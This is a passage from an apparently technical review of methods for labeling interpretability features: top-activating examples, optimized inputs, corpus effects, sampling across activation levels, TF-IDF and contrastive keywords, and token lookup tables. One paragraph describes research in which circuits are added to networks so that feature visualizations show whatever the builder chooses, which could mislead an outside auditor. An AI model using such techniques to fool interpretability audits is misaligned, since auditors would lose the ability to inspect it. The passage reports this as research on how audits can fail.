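Exact matching penalizes lists that only suggest a category. A person who reads "her, she, herself" will expect "hers" as well, but exact matching counts only the listed words. An LLM judge infers the missing words, as a human reader would, but it may infer the wrong ones. FADE's scores for TF-IDF keywords and unembedding tokens therefore depend on both the list and GPT-4o mini's interpretation of it.

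## Reading a feature from its top-activating examples

The most direct label for a feature is a list of texts that make it fire. A researcher runs the model over a corpus, records the activation $a_t(x)$ on every token $t$ of every text $x$, and gives each text the score

$$s(x) = \max_t a_t(x).$$

The label is the $k$ highest-scoring texts, usually with the firing tokens highlighted. The studies below use between one and forty examples per feature. Nobody has to describe the feature in words until a reader reads the list and decides what the texts have in common.

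Most other labels, including keyword counts, token patterns and LLM-written sentences, usually start from the same few top-activating examples, so a skewed list skews all of them. Labels read from the weights are the main exception. A reader of the raw list can see which examples don't fit, while a sentence written from it tends to obscure them. But the raw list is harder to score than a keyword list because it gives no explicit prediction about a new text.

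### Real examples and optimized inputs

Instead of searching a corpus, researchers can construct an input that makes a feature fire as strongly as possible. This technique, activation maximization, is mostly used on image models, where people also call it feature visualization. It starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that raises the activation:

$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \eta\,\nabla_x a(x_i),$$

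where $\eta$ is the step size. The plain version produces images that look like noise, so researchers add terms that favor smoother pictures. They often add another term that makes the images in a batch differ from one another, because a polysemantic unit has more than one kind of trigger. Pixels suit this method because they vary continuously. Tokens don't, and most work on language models uses real texts.

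*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) gives the example of a unit that responds to feathers. The real images that activate it most strongly would probably all show birds, so a viewer couldn't tell whether the unit responds to the feathers, the beaks, the claws or the blue sky behind them. Images optimized to activate the unit should, in principle, contain only what it responds to.

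In controlled experiments, however, people learned more from real images than from optimized ones. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed participants nine images that strongly activate a unit of the image classifier Inception V1 and nine at the opposite extreme. Participants then had to pick which of two new photographs activates the unit strongly, a task where guessing would be right 50% of the time. They chose correctly 82% of the time with optimized images and 92% with real ones, which the experimenters had included only as a baseline. They were also about 3.7 seconds faster with real images. When they saw only one strongly activating image, they chose correctly 65% of the time with optimized images and 73% with real ones.

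The first experiment had only ten participants, but a second with 23 gave the same result, and people who knew the technique did no better than those who didn't. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel then ran the task online with more than 1,900 participants and 767 units from nine vision models. Participants did better with real images than with synthetic ones on every model tested with both. They were right about 80% of the time with real images, and newer, larger models were no easier to read than the oldest one. The same article estimates that testing the roughly 7,000 units of one small model this way would cost about $25,000, or more than $3 per unit.

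Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, found a possible reason for the weakness of optimized images. In an ordinary classifier, an image optimized for a class and real photographs of that class activate largely different units through the first two thirds of the network. An image optimized to excite a unit may therefore show little about how the unit responds to photographs.

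Geirhos and colleagues also added circuits to networks so that images optimized to activate a unit show whatever the builder chooses, such as the Mona Lisa, while the networks' accuracy on real photographs hardly changes. A developer could use this to mislead an outside auditor. This particular manipulation doesn't affect real top-activating examples, because the added circuit doesn't change the unit's response to real photographs.

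They proved that a reader can generally infer very little about a function from its highest and lowest values and where it reaches them, which limits any label based on extremes. For any rule a reader uses to predict the other values, some network has the same two extremes but differs from the prediction by at least half the unit's range on some input. This is a worst case, and real networks may behave better, but top examples aren't guaranteed to be useful, so their usefulness needs to be measured for each kind of network.

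### Different corpora, different meanings

A feature's top-activating examples depend on what the corpus contains. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how misleading this can be in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran 624,712 sentences from four corpora through BERT, an early Google language model that turns each sentence into a vector of 768 numbers. The corpora were Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. Bolukbasi and colleagues treated each of the 768 numbers as a neuron and, for each neuron, looked at the ten sentences in each corpus with the highest values.

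For neuron 221, the top Quora questions are about the meaning of songs, including ones by Eric Clapton and Johnny Cash. In the Wikipedia passages, the top sentences begin with a date and describe an event, such as the Battle of Britain or plans for a football stadium. In the novels, characters take something out of a pocket or a briefcase. Each list alone would support a confident label, but the three labels would be unrelated.

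To see how common this is, they had two annotators look for a shared pattern in each set of ten sentences. The annotators knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not how they had been chosen. Some sets were the top sentences for a neuron or for a random direction (an arbitrary mix of the 768 numbers), and the rest were random sentences.

| What the ten sentences were | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
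|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Random directions raise a more serious problem than neuron 221. Their top sentences looked as meaningful as a neuron's, even though there is no reason to expect an arbitrary mix of BERT's neurons to represent anything. A coherent list is therefore no evidence that the model uses the direction. Neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora, but this figure is probably based on a handful of neurons, because the 25 sets are spread over the corpora.

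Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to geometry. Sentences from one corpus lie close together in BERT's vector space and apart from the other corpora, so the sentences farthest along a given direction differ from corpus to corpus. Neighboring sentences also tend to be similar, so ten from the same edge of a cluster will usually share a topic, whether or not the direction tracks it. Outliers made the illusion worse on Quora, where the 1% of questions farthest from the others filled 48% of all top-ten places. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top sentences for 56 neurons. However, the illusion remained after the outliers were removed.

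The annotators contributed too. One found 0.56 patterns per direction and another 1.6, which suggests that some of the patterns came from the reader.

Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at the whole range of activations and found that some of BERT's directions carried a stable meaning. They split each of four corpora into fifths by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from one fifth to the next. Chance alone would produce such a trend for 1.7% of neuron-word pairs. In any single corpus, 23% to 30% of pairs showed one, but only 1.9% did in all four. That is still far more than chance would produce in four corpora at once, but most of the trends found in one corpus did not carry over to the others.

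SAE features may suffer less from this than BERT's neurons because an SAE feature is inactive on nearly all text, whereas BERT's neurons have some value on every sentence. Paulo and colleagues compared labels made from two large text collections for features of Gemma 2 9B and found little difference, with median detection scores of 0.74 and 0.76. But both collections are broad mixtures, and similar scores don't show that a feature received the same label from each. An auditor who has only customer-service chats is more like someone reading neuron 221 on Quora. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend repeating the reading on several datasets.

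### What the strongest examples leave out

A feature that fires on 0.1% of tokens fires 10,000 times in a corpus of ten million tokens. Its forty strongest examples cover 0.4% of those firings, and the rest may look quite different.

The best-known case is a feature of Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic named after the Golden Gate Bridge. The forum post *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) accepts that the name fits when the feature fires very strongly. But its author estimated from Anthropic's graph that such firings make up less than 10% of the total, and that the feature typically fires on text unrelated to the bridge. The author read the graph by eye, so the exact share is uncertain.

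A commenter replied that strong activations matter more, because removing the weak ones does less damage to the model's predictions. The commenter proposed weighting each firing by its strength:

$$\text{weighted share} = \frac{\text{sum of activations on texts about the bridge}}{\text{sum of all activations}}.$$

The two ways of counting can give very different results. Suppose 10% of firings concern the bridge and have an average activation of 8, while the other 90% average 0.5. The label then covers 10% of firings but 64% of the total activation.

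Which figure matters depends on what the label is for. Someone who steers a model by forcing the feature to a very high value needs the label to be right only for the feature's strongest activations. The post contrasts this with an alarm that shuts a model down whenever a "code error" feature fires. If most of that feature's weaker activations are unrelated to errors, the alarm will go off constantly, and raising its threshold will make it miss some real errors. The commenter also conceded that weak activations can matter, since several features firing weakly together might represent something that none of them represents alone.

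Experiments on vision models provide good evidence on this problem. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated their task for two models, still showing participants the strongest examples as references but asking them to judge less extreme photographs, from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile, and with optimized images as references it fell almost to chance.

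The activations tapered off smoothly with no second peak, so there was no sign that the weaker photographs formed a separate group with its own meaning, which would have made the task unfair. The units that people interpreted best in the easy version did not reliably stay interpretable in the harder ones. A clear set of top examples is therefore a poor guide to whether a label will fit a feature's ordinary activations.

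### What the examples happen to share

Even when the top examples are typical, a reader has to work out which of their shared properties the feature responds to. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) measured how well people do this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering part of the picture. In one copy the patch lowered the activation as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more. To do this reliably, they had to know which part of the picture the unit responds to.

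Participants chose correctly 67% of the time when shown nine top-activating real images, and did equally well with optimized images. Participants who saw no examples scored 60%. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered scored 63%. The experiment's two designers scored 73% with real images and 62% without any.

The examples added only about seven points for ordinary participants, whereas people in the earlier study, who only had to recognize the right kind of image, reached 92%. The tasks differ in other ways, and a square patch is a crude tool, but people seem to learn from top examples what sort of picture activates a unit and much less about what in the picture activates it. Readers of text examples run the same risk. Highlighting the token where the feature fired reduces that risk but doesn't show which of the surrounding words the feature depended on.

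### Forty features from Gemma 3

The forum post on the Dallas graph, *How a failed experiment broke (and fixed) my view on feature labels*, describes a small 2026 experiment that tested whether a feature's strongest examples predict even the next few. It used 40 random features from an SAE with 262,000 features, trained on layer 41 of Gemma 3 27B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labeled each feature from its five strongest examples. In two variants, it worked from another model's verbal descriptions of Gemma's activations on those examples. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scored the labels on examples 6 to 15, mixed with texts that activate other features.

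Detection and fuzzing scores were close to chance for all three kinds of label. By embedding similarity, about 40% of the labels were closer to the non-activating texts.

Feature 62551 shows how this can happen. Its three strongest examples are about making money on Redbubble, a website that prints designs on demand. Since these were three of the five examples used to write the label, it mentions pieces of the word "Redbubble" and function words in instructions for using the site. But the fourth example resembles the FAQ page of a shop that sells honey, the seventh is a release note for a bug fix, and the eighth is an encyclopedia-style article about Veerappan, an Indian bandit. A person reading the raw list down to the eighth example would have noticed that something was wrong.

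The author blames the split between examples for writing labels and examples for testing them, now considering it inadequate because the top five examples are a poor guide to weaker activations. That may be right for feature 62551, but it is a surprising explanation for an average near chance, because ranks 6 to 15 are still close to the top of the list for any feature that fires often.

The results also conflict with a much larger test. When Paulo and colleagues wrote labels only from top examples and scored them over the whole activation range, the median score was 0.73 for fuzzing and 0.72 for detection. They showed the explainer 40 examples, but in a separate comparison, labels written from ten examples drawn from across the range scored only about 0.03 lower than labels written from forty. Using only five would have to lower the scores much more than that to bring them to 0.5.

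Chance doesn't explain the gap either. Forty features with 20 texts each give 800 judgments per labeling method, enough to distinguish a true average of 0.75 from 0.5. The non-activating texts weren't unusually hard, since they came from unrelated features. This SAE may have many features without a clear meaning, or something in the scoring may have gone wrong, as the author also suspects. Including a few features with labels already known to be good would have helped decide between these explanations, but the experiment had no such control.

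The 40% figure also needs care, because a label that carried no information would match the wrong texts better about half the time. A fair coin gives 16 or fewer heads in 40 tosses about 13% of the time, so 16 labels out of 40 is hard to distinguish from guessing. The average difference in cosine similarity was only 0.01 to 0.02. The labels therefore look uninformative by that measure, but this doesn't show that they mislead readers. The post covers one SAE, one layer and 40 features, so it is best read as a warning to test top-example labels on examples that the labeler has not seen.

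### Sampling across activation levels

The usual remedy is to draw examples from the feature's whole range of activation strengths. A researcher sorts the recorded activating texts by strength, divides them into ten groups of equal size, and takes a few from each. Drawing at random from all activating texts has a similar effect. Neither method needs an LLM, and neither needs another run over the corpus if the first run saved the weaker activations too.

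Paulo and colleagues compared these choices on more than 500 features. They gave the explainer 40 examples per feature each time, and drew the test texts equally from all ten bands.

| How they chose the examples | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| At random from all activating texts | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Equally from each band | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
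| Label from another feature | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Sampling from every band raises the median score by 0.04 on fuzzing and 0.02 on detection, and lowers it by 0.02 on embedding similarity. The gains are modest, about the same as those from giving the explainer forty examples instead of ten in the same experiments. They occur because labels written from the strongest examples are narrower and miss more of the weak activations, although they are better at excluding texts that don't activate the feature.

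For some features, sampling examples from the whole range makes the label worse, which the medians don't show. One feature's strongest examples are clearly about food, often leftovers, and the label written from them scored 0.89 on both detection and fuzzing. Given examples from the whole range, the explainer wrote a vague label about words near prepositions and articles. That label scored 0.54 on detection and 0.57 on fuzzing, close to what a label from another feature would score. For the "buffer" feature described earlier, the wider sample gave the better label. Since writing a label costs far less than scoring it, it makes sense to write one from each kind of sample and score them only where they disagree.

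All of these scores are for sentences that an LLM wrote from the examples. It is less clear how much a person gains from seeing weaker examples, and forty snippets per feature is a lot to read. Borowski and colleagues found that people tended to do better with nine images than with one, and better when they also saw the opposite extreme. An SAE feature has no opposite extreme because its lowest value is zero. The nearest equivalent would be a few hard negatives.

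How the bands are cut also changes what a reader sees. Anthropic displayed its examples in bands of equal width, such as 0 to 10% of the maximum activation, then 10 to 20%. If most firings are weak, as with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the upper bands fill most of the display but hold few of the firings. Bands with equal numbers of texts can leave out the strongest examples. If forty examples are drawn evenly from ten such bands, four come from the strongest tenth, and about two times in three none of those four is from the strongest 1%, where the clearest examples may be. The post on the Golden Gate Bridge feature suggests an easy fix for equal-width bands, which is to print each band's share of all firings beside it.

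## Keywords extracted from the texts that activate a feature

A feature can be labeled with the most distinctive words in the texts that activate it, meaning words that are common in those texts and uncommon elsewhere. A label such as "bone, osteomyelitis, bone grafts" is much faster to read than forty snippets. Methods differ in which texts they compare against and in how they treat very common and very rare words, and these choices largely determine which words appear in the label.

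### TF-IDF

The standard method is TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency. It scores a word $w$ in a text $d$ as

$$\text{TF-IDF}(w, d) = \text{tf}(w, d) \cdot \ln\frac{N}{\text{df}(w)}.$$

Here $\text{tf}(w,d)$ is the number of times the word occurs in the text, $N$ is the number of documents in a background collection, and $\text{df}(w)$ is the number of those documents that contain the word. Suppose the background collection contains 1,000 medical documents.

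| Word | Uses in the text | Documents containing it | $\ln(N/\text{df})$ | TF-IDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bone | 3 | 50 | 3.00 | 8.99 |
| cells | 4 | 400 | 0.92 | 3.67 |
| patients | 5 | 900 | 0.11 | 0.53 |

"Patients" appears most often in the text but ranks last because nine in ten medical documents contain it. A word that occurs in every document scores zero no matter how often it appears in the text. Researchers label a feature by averaging these scores over several activating texts and keeping the highest-scoring words.

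### Contrasting activating and non-activating texts

TF-IDF measures how rare a word is across all the texts, whether or not they activate the feature. Contrastive methods count words separately in activating and non-activating texts. The table applies five contrastive methods to invented counts for a feature about bone, with 2,000 words of activating text and 100,000 words of non-activating text.

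| Word | Uses, activating | Uses, non-activating | Difference in share (points) | Log-odds ratio | PMI | Class-based TF-IDF | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bone | 30 | 50 | 1.45 | 3.42 | 2.95 | 194 | 14.8 |
| graft | 8 | 20 | 0.38 | 3.00 | 2.68 | 60 | 7.2 |
| the | 134 | 6,000 | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 299 | 1.3 |
| recognised | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 3.91 | 3.24 | 10 | 2.8 |

The simplest measure subtracts a word's share of the non-activating text from its share of the activating text. It ranks "the" above "graft", even though 134 uses of "the" where 120 are expected is well within chance. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) found the same problem in *Fightin' Words* when they compared Democratic and Republican speeches on abortion in the US Senate. "To" and "the" dominated the word lists, although the lists also picked up real differences, such as Democrats talking about women and Republicans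 about babies.

When function words top a keyword list, people usually delete common words with a stop list. Monroe and colleagues object that function words rank high because they are frequent, and frequent words vary most by chance. A stop list would delete "her", which surely matters in a debate about abortion, and keep "Senate" as a supposedly Democratic word.

Ratios solve the problem of common words. If a word occurs $a$ times among $n_A$ activating words and $b$ times among $n_B$ others, its log-odds ratio is

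$$\ln\frac{a}{n_A - a} - \ln\frac{b}{n_B - b}.$$

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is nearly the same as the log-odds ratio. *PromptNCE* (2026) uses it for another task, as the logarithm of the ratio of a conditional probability to the overall probability, which here is $\ln\left(P(w \mid \text{activating}) / P(w)\right)$. Both measures rank "the" at the bottom, but they rank "recognised" first based on a single use in each group. If the word had never occurred in the non-activating texts, its log-odds ratio would be infinite.

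Monroe and colleagues therefore recommend shrinkage, which pulls estimates based on little data toward a common value. This involves adding a small prior count to every word and dividing the log-odds ratio by its standard error, roughly $\sqrt{1/a + 1/b}$. Even without the prior, the z-scores in the table are the only column that ranks "bone" first and "graft" second. They are better for ranking words than for testing significance. topica's software guide, *Distinguishing words*, treats scores beyond 1.96 as significant at the 95% level, and "recognised" passes that threshold, but so would about 500 words by chance in a vocabulary of 10,000.

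Class-based TF-IDF comes from *BERTopic* (2022), a method for finding topics by clustering documents. It joins all the texts of a class into one long document and scores a word as

$$\text{tf}(w, c) \cdot \ln\left(1 + \frac{A}{f_w}\right),$$

where, as *Automatic Generation of Behavioral Test Cases For Natural Language Processing* (2024) explains, $A$ is the average number of words per class and $f_w$ is the word's frequency across all classes. For features, each class would be one feature's activating texts. The logarithm never reaches zero, so "the" comes first in the table. *Investigating Thematic Patterns and User Preferences in LLM Interactions using BERTopic* (2025) handles this with a stop list, while *An Explainable Approach to Document-level Translation Evaluation with Topic Modeling* (2026) goes back to $\ln(N/\text{df})$, which gives no weight to a word found in every document.

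### What topic modeling found out about word lists

Topic modeling researchers have used top words as labels for much longer. A topic model such as latent Dirichlet allocation represents each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a probability distribution over words. Like an SAE feature, a topic has a number but no name after training, and readers usually see only its most probable words.

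Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, tested whether such lists make sense to people. In their word intrusion task, participants see a topic's five most probable words and an intruder, which is improbable in this topic but probable in another, and try to pick out the intruder. "Apple" is easy to spot among "dog, cat, horse, pig, cow". For one topic from *New York Times* articles, seven of the eight participants picked "taxis" among political words such as "legislation" and "republican", although "taxis" was one of the topic's top words.

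The models that best predicted unseen text often had the least readable topics. Chang and colleagues also suggest that topics become less useful to people as they become more fine-grained, which resembles the trouble explainers have with wide SAEs.

Word intrusion tests only whether a list is coherent. In a second task, topic intrusion, participants see the start of a document and four word lists, and pick the list that does not belong. This is closer to how a feature label should be tested, because a coherent list can still describe the wrong feature. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021) describes a simpler alternative, in which people rate each list, usually on a three-point scale.

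*When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026) reports that tests with human annotators remain rare compared with automated metrics, largely because annotators cost money. The paper adds a test of whether people see two topics' words as distinct. No one seems to use a comparable test for SAE features, though two neighboring features could easily get the same keywords.

In *Beyond Top Words*, Joh and Yu (2026) compared methods of describing the same set of topics. For a topic from a political newsgroup, TF-IDF and class-based TF-IDF both led to the name "Gun rights", while labels from SAE features led to "American culture wars", which also covers the arguments about sexuality and morality. An LLM that read sample documents made the opposite kind of error on a newswire topic about crude oil, which it named "Ecuador oil crisis". Joh and Yu chose these examples to illustrate their own method, so the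 examples show what can go wrong but not how often.

### Keywords and LLM labels in medical search

Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) compare the two kinds of label most directly, in *Explanations that Transfer*. They work at the health company Doctolib and wanted to explain why a medical search engine returns particular passages. Such an engine uses an embedder, a model that turns a whole question or passage into one vector, and returns the passages whose vectors are most similar to the question's.

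The SAE represents each vector with at most 64 of 3,072 features. It was trained on CURE, a collection of 244,600 passages from the biomedical literature and 2,000 clinical questions, both to reconstruct the vectors and to keep questions close to their relevant passages. Each feature activates on a whole passage rather than on a single token.

For each feature, they took the five passages and five questions that activate it most and made three labels:

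- *Keywords.* They averaged the TF-IDF scores of single words and two-word phrases over the ten texts and kept the highest. Feature 2177 got "bone, osteomyelitis, cells, bone grafts, recognised".
- *An LLM-written explanation.* MedGemma, a medical model with 4 billion parameters, saw the same ten texts with their activation values, plus two passages on which the feature does not fire. It wrote a topic, a description of one or two sentences and up to ten keywords. For feature 2177, it described texts about bone tissue, regeneration, remodeling and cells.
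- *Snippets.* The third label is simply those twelve texts.

MedGemma then used each label to estimate the probability that the feature fires on each new text. Each feature was tested on up to three texts where it ranks among the 20 strongest features and up to three where it is inactive. Bouchacourt and Brison excluded every passage from any article that had contributed to the label. The score is the correlation between the estimated probabilities and whether the feature actually fires. They scored 2,379 features on CURE.

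The study also applied the CURE labels, unchanged, to five other collections. Like CURE, MIRIAD and NFCorpus draw mostly on medical papers. The three parts of R2MED pair questions from StackExchange forums with web pages and Wikipedia articles. As a check on MedGemma, the study repeated the scoring with two other small models, including Qwen 2.5-3B.

| Collection | Keywords | LLM label | Snippets | Keywords (Qwen) | LLM label (Qwen) | Snippets (Qwen) |
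|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURE | 0.439 | 0.440 | 0.308 | 0.373 | 0.360 | 0.382 |
| MIRIAD | 0.313 | 0.334 | 0.216 | 0.279 | 0.238 | 0.147 |
| NFCorpus | 0.236 | 0.257 | 0.190 | 0.263 | 0.211 | 0.146 |
| R2MED Bioinformatics | 0.276 | 0.290 | 0.183 | 0.214 | 0.177 | 0.111 |
| R2MED Biology | 0.235 | 0.226 | 0.142 | 0.145 | 0.117 | 0.041 |
| R2MED Medical Sciences | 0.281 | 0.286 | 0.173 | 0.173 | 0.149 | 0.083 |

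With MedGemma as the scorer, keywords and LLM labels score equally well on CURE. The LLM labels are slightly ahead on four of the transfer collections, and keywords are ahead on Biology. A second embedder gives similar results. With Google's Gemini embeddings, the LLM labels score 0.01 to 0.03 higher than keywords on all six collections. All scores are lower on the transfer collections than on CURE but remain positive, so the labels partly carry over.

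Snippets did worst in every row with MedGemma, although they contain all the evidence behind the other two labels. One reason is that MedGemma overestimated the chance of firing when it had snippets. In a separate run on CURE, it gave inactive texts an average probability of 0.27 with snippets, 0.11 with keywords and 0.06 with the LLM label. A 4-billion-parameter model may be bad at finding what twelve medical texts have in common, so this result is weak evidence of how a doctor or a stronger model would use snippets.

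### How much the tie is worth

MedGemma both wrote and scored the LLM labels, which could favor its own wording. With Qwen, which wrote none of the labels, as the scorer, keywords scored higher than the LLM labels on all six collections. With Gemma 3-4B, the third scorer, keywords scored higher on four of the five transfer collections but lower on CURE (0.453 against 0.482). This pattern is consistent with MedGemma favoring its own labels, but Qwen was also a weaker scorer in general and may handle short lists better. Neither method has a clear lead, because their order depends on the scorer.

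The scorers agreed with each other most when they used LLM labels. The correlation between two models' predictions ranged from 0.49 to 0.83 for those labels, 0.42 to 0.71 for keywords and 0.17 to 0.56 for snippets. LLM labels are sentences, which leave less room for interpretation than a list of words. But higher agreement doesn't guarantee higher accuracy, and Qwen was less accurate with the sentences.

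The test also did little to penalize broad labels. It included no hard negatives, so "bone" would score well even if the feature responded only to bone grafts. The positives also excluded weaker activations. When Bouchacourt and Brison included weaker activations, the average probability that MedGemma gave with keywords fell from 0.53 for a text's five strongest features to 0.19 for those ranked 46 to 64. That was not far above the 0.11 average for inactive features.

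Five clinicians took a version of the same test, using a feature's generated description to judge 30 passages on a four-point scale. Their averaged answers had a correlation of 0.81 with the truth and were right on 27 passages. All three errors were missed activations. The 30 features came from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, about 2.5% of those scored on CURE, so the result shows that people can use the best labels, but not how well they would do with a typical one. With only 30 passages, the result is also consistent with a true accuracy from about 73% to 98%. The article gives no separate human results for keywords.

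The tie may not extend to features inside a language model, which fire on particular tokens. Puri and colleagues got clearly better input scores for such features from their own LLM labels than from keywords. Their explainer received information about which tokens each feature fired on, while TF-IDF used every word in a sentence, whether or not the feature fired on it.

The size of the explainer matters too. Puri and colleagues ran their pipeline with six different models.

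| Source of the label | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF keywords | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

Keywords beat the smallest model but fall further behind as the models get larger. MedGemma, with 4 billion parameters, is near the small end of this range. A stronger explainer might therefore have beaten keywords in medical search, where MedGemma only tied with them, but Bouchacourt and Brison did not try one.

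### How keyword labels go wrong

The most common error is probably that the keywords name the topic of the texts instead of what triggers the feature. Suppose a feature fires on "after" in sentences about what happened after an operation. The keywords will be "surgery", "incision" and "recovery", and a reader will expect the feature to fire on every text about surgery. It helps to count only words near the firing token or to average the activation on each token, but document-level features have no such token.

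LLM-written labels built from the same few texts can have the same fault. MedGemma labeled one medical feature "venous thromboembolism prevention", but it is active on a question about preventing aortic aneurysms and on an article about preventing Alzheimer's disease that has nothing to do with blood clots. The feature seems to respond to prevention in general. Another feature, labeled "pandemic impact", is active on a question about the impact of kidney stones on quality of life.

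Keyword extraction also misses features that activate on common function words. Puri and colleagues' instructions to their explainer include an example with the phrases "all for one", "all at once" and "all over the world", where the right label is the word "all". TF-IDF gives "all" almost no weight because most documents contain it, and a stop list removes it altogether. The extracted keywords would be other words from those sentences.

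Many features aren't about topics. Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026), in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, found that even on a biology textbook, many highly active features reflect punctuation, formatting or broad patterns of discourse. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) reports that small groups of features distinguish parts of speech, including closed classes such as pronouns and prepositions, which are the words on a typical stop list. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) identifies features that track a token's position within a sentence or paragraph. TF-IDF will still return a list of keywords for these positional features, although no keyword could describe them.

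Word counts also ignore negation and word order. "The scan showed a fracture" and "The scan showed no fracture" both become "scan, showed, fracture" once a stop list has removed "the", "a" and "no". A feature for injuries that doctors have ruled out would get the same label as a feature for injuries they have found. Counting two-word phrases recovers "no fracture" if "no" is not on the stop list, but it misses the negation in "no evidence of a fracture", where the two words are further apart.

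With only ten activating texts, one unusual text can add its own words to the label. Common software scales each text's TF-IDF scores so that their squares sum to one, which gives words in short texts large scores. In a question with four equally rare words, each word scores 0.5. Averaged over ten texts, a word that occurs only in that question scores 0.05, more than a word that scores 0.04 in all ten. A similar effect may explain why "recognised" appears in the label for the bone feature. Requiring a keyword to occur in at least three of the ten texts would remove most such words.

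Finally, a text's keywords depend on the background collection it is compared with. The table compares the text from the TF-IDF example, which uses "bone" three times, "cells" four times and "patients" five times, with three imaginary collections of 1,000 documents each. The number of documents containing each word is in parentheses.

| Background | bone | cells | patients | Top keyword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
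| General medicine | 8.99 (50) | 3.67 (400) | 0.53 (900) | bone |
| Orthopedics | 0.32 (900) | 6.44 (200) | 0.53 (900) | cells |
| General web text | 15.9 (5) | 18.4 (10) | 19.6 (20) | patients |

Each of these lists correctly shows how the text differs from its background collection, but a reader who sees only the keywords can't tell which comparison produced them. A keyword label should therefore name the background collection.

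Winnicki and colleagues wanted to isolate the biology features in their textbook, so they compared it with textbooks on world history and geology to filter out features common to all textbooks. Choosing comparison texts in this way also works for keywords.

For a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "can't", comparing the activating texts with random text will make "stop" the top keyword. A second comparison might use 100 activating texts, 60 of which contain "don't", and 100 texts that contain "stop" but do not activate the feature, five of which contain "don't". Based on the share of texts that contain each word, "stop" then has a PMI of $\ln(1.00/1.00) = 0$ and drops off the keyword list, while "don't" has a PMI of $\ln(0.60/0.325) = 0.61$ and rises to the top along with "can't". It is worth running both comparisons, without a stop list, to find both the word and its context.

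## Labels from token statistics and short patterns

Keyword extraction counts words across whole texts, so it can identify the topic but miss the word that made the feature fire. A researcher who has a record of the feature's activation on every token can instead list the tokens it fires on and, where needed, the tokens just before them. These labels describe some features almost perfectly and others hardly at all, and a short calculation often shows which kind a given feature is.

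### The token lookup table

A token lookup table holds the feature's average activation on each token in the vocabulary. If $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $a_t$ is the activation there, the entry for token $v$ is

$$T(v) = \mathbb{E}[a_t \mid x_t = v].$$

The label is the few tokens with the highest entries. The whole table can also serve as a predictor that outputs $T(x_t)$ at every position. On the data behind the table, no predictor that sees only the current token has a smaller mean squared error. The share of the variance it explains is

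$$R^2 = \frac{\text{Var}(T(x_t))}{\text{Var}(a_t)},$$

and its correlation with the true activations is the square root of that share.

Take the feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "can't". Suppose again that "stop" occurs 1,000 times in a million tokens and that the feature fires on 100 of these, now with a strength of 10 each time. The table's entry for "stop" is 1 and every other entry is 0, so its prediction on "stop" is nine too low where the feature fires and one too high where it doesn't. The predictions have a variance of about 0.001 and the activations about 0.01, so the table explains 10% of the variance ($R^2$ = 0.1) and has a correlation of 0.32. Someone who saw only the token list couldn't tell that the feature also depends on the previous word, which is a good reason to print $R^2$ beside the list.

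Rare tokens cause the same problem here as in keyword lists. If a token occurs only once and the feature happens to fire at 8 there, the token gets an entry of 8 and ranks above "stop". A minimum count removes most such entries. The marker that begins each text may also need to be excluded. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, left it out of their token counts because it accounts for most of the activations of many neurons.

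Bills and colleagues used lookup tables as a baseline for GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the study compared the tables, layer by layer, with GPT-4's explanations of the top-activating texts and with its explanations of the tables' top entries. Scores were generally low and fell in deeper layers. Of the 307,200 neurons that Bills and colleagues explained, just over 1,000, or about one in 300, got an explanation that scored at least 0.8.

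The third entrant uses the same evidence as the second, so any difference between them comes from turning numbers into a sentence and back. One member of the team also found many of the less trivial neurons, including some that respond to similes, by comparing explanations with token baselines. A neuron that a table predicts badly is worth a closer look, since something other than the current token must be driving it.

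Extending the table to pairs of tokens would fix the "stop" label, because "don't stop" and "can't stop" would each have an entry of 10. But GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and so about 2.5 billion possible pairs, most of which never occur in any sample, and the problem is worse for triples. A practical method has to determine how much context each feature needs and store only that.

### Neuron to Graph, step by step

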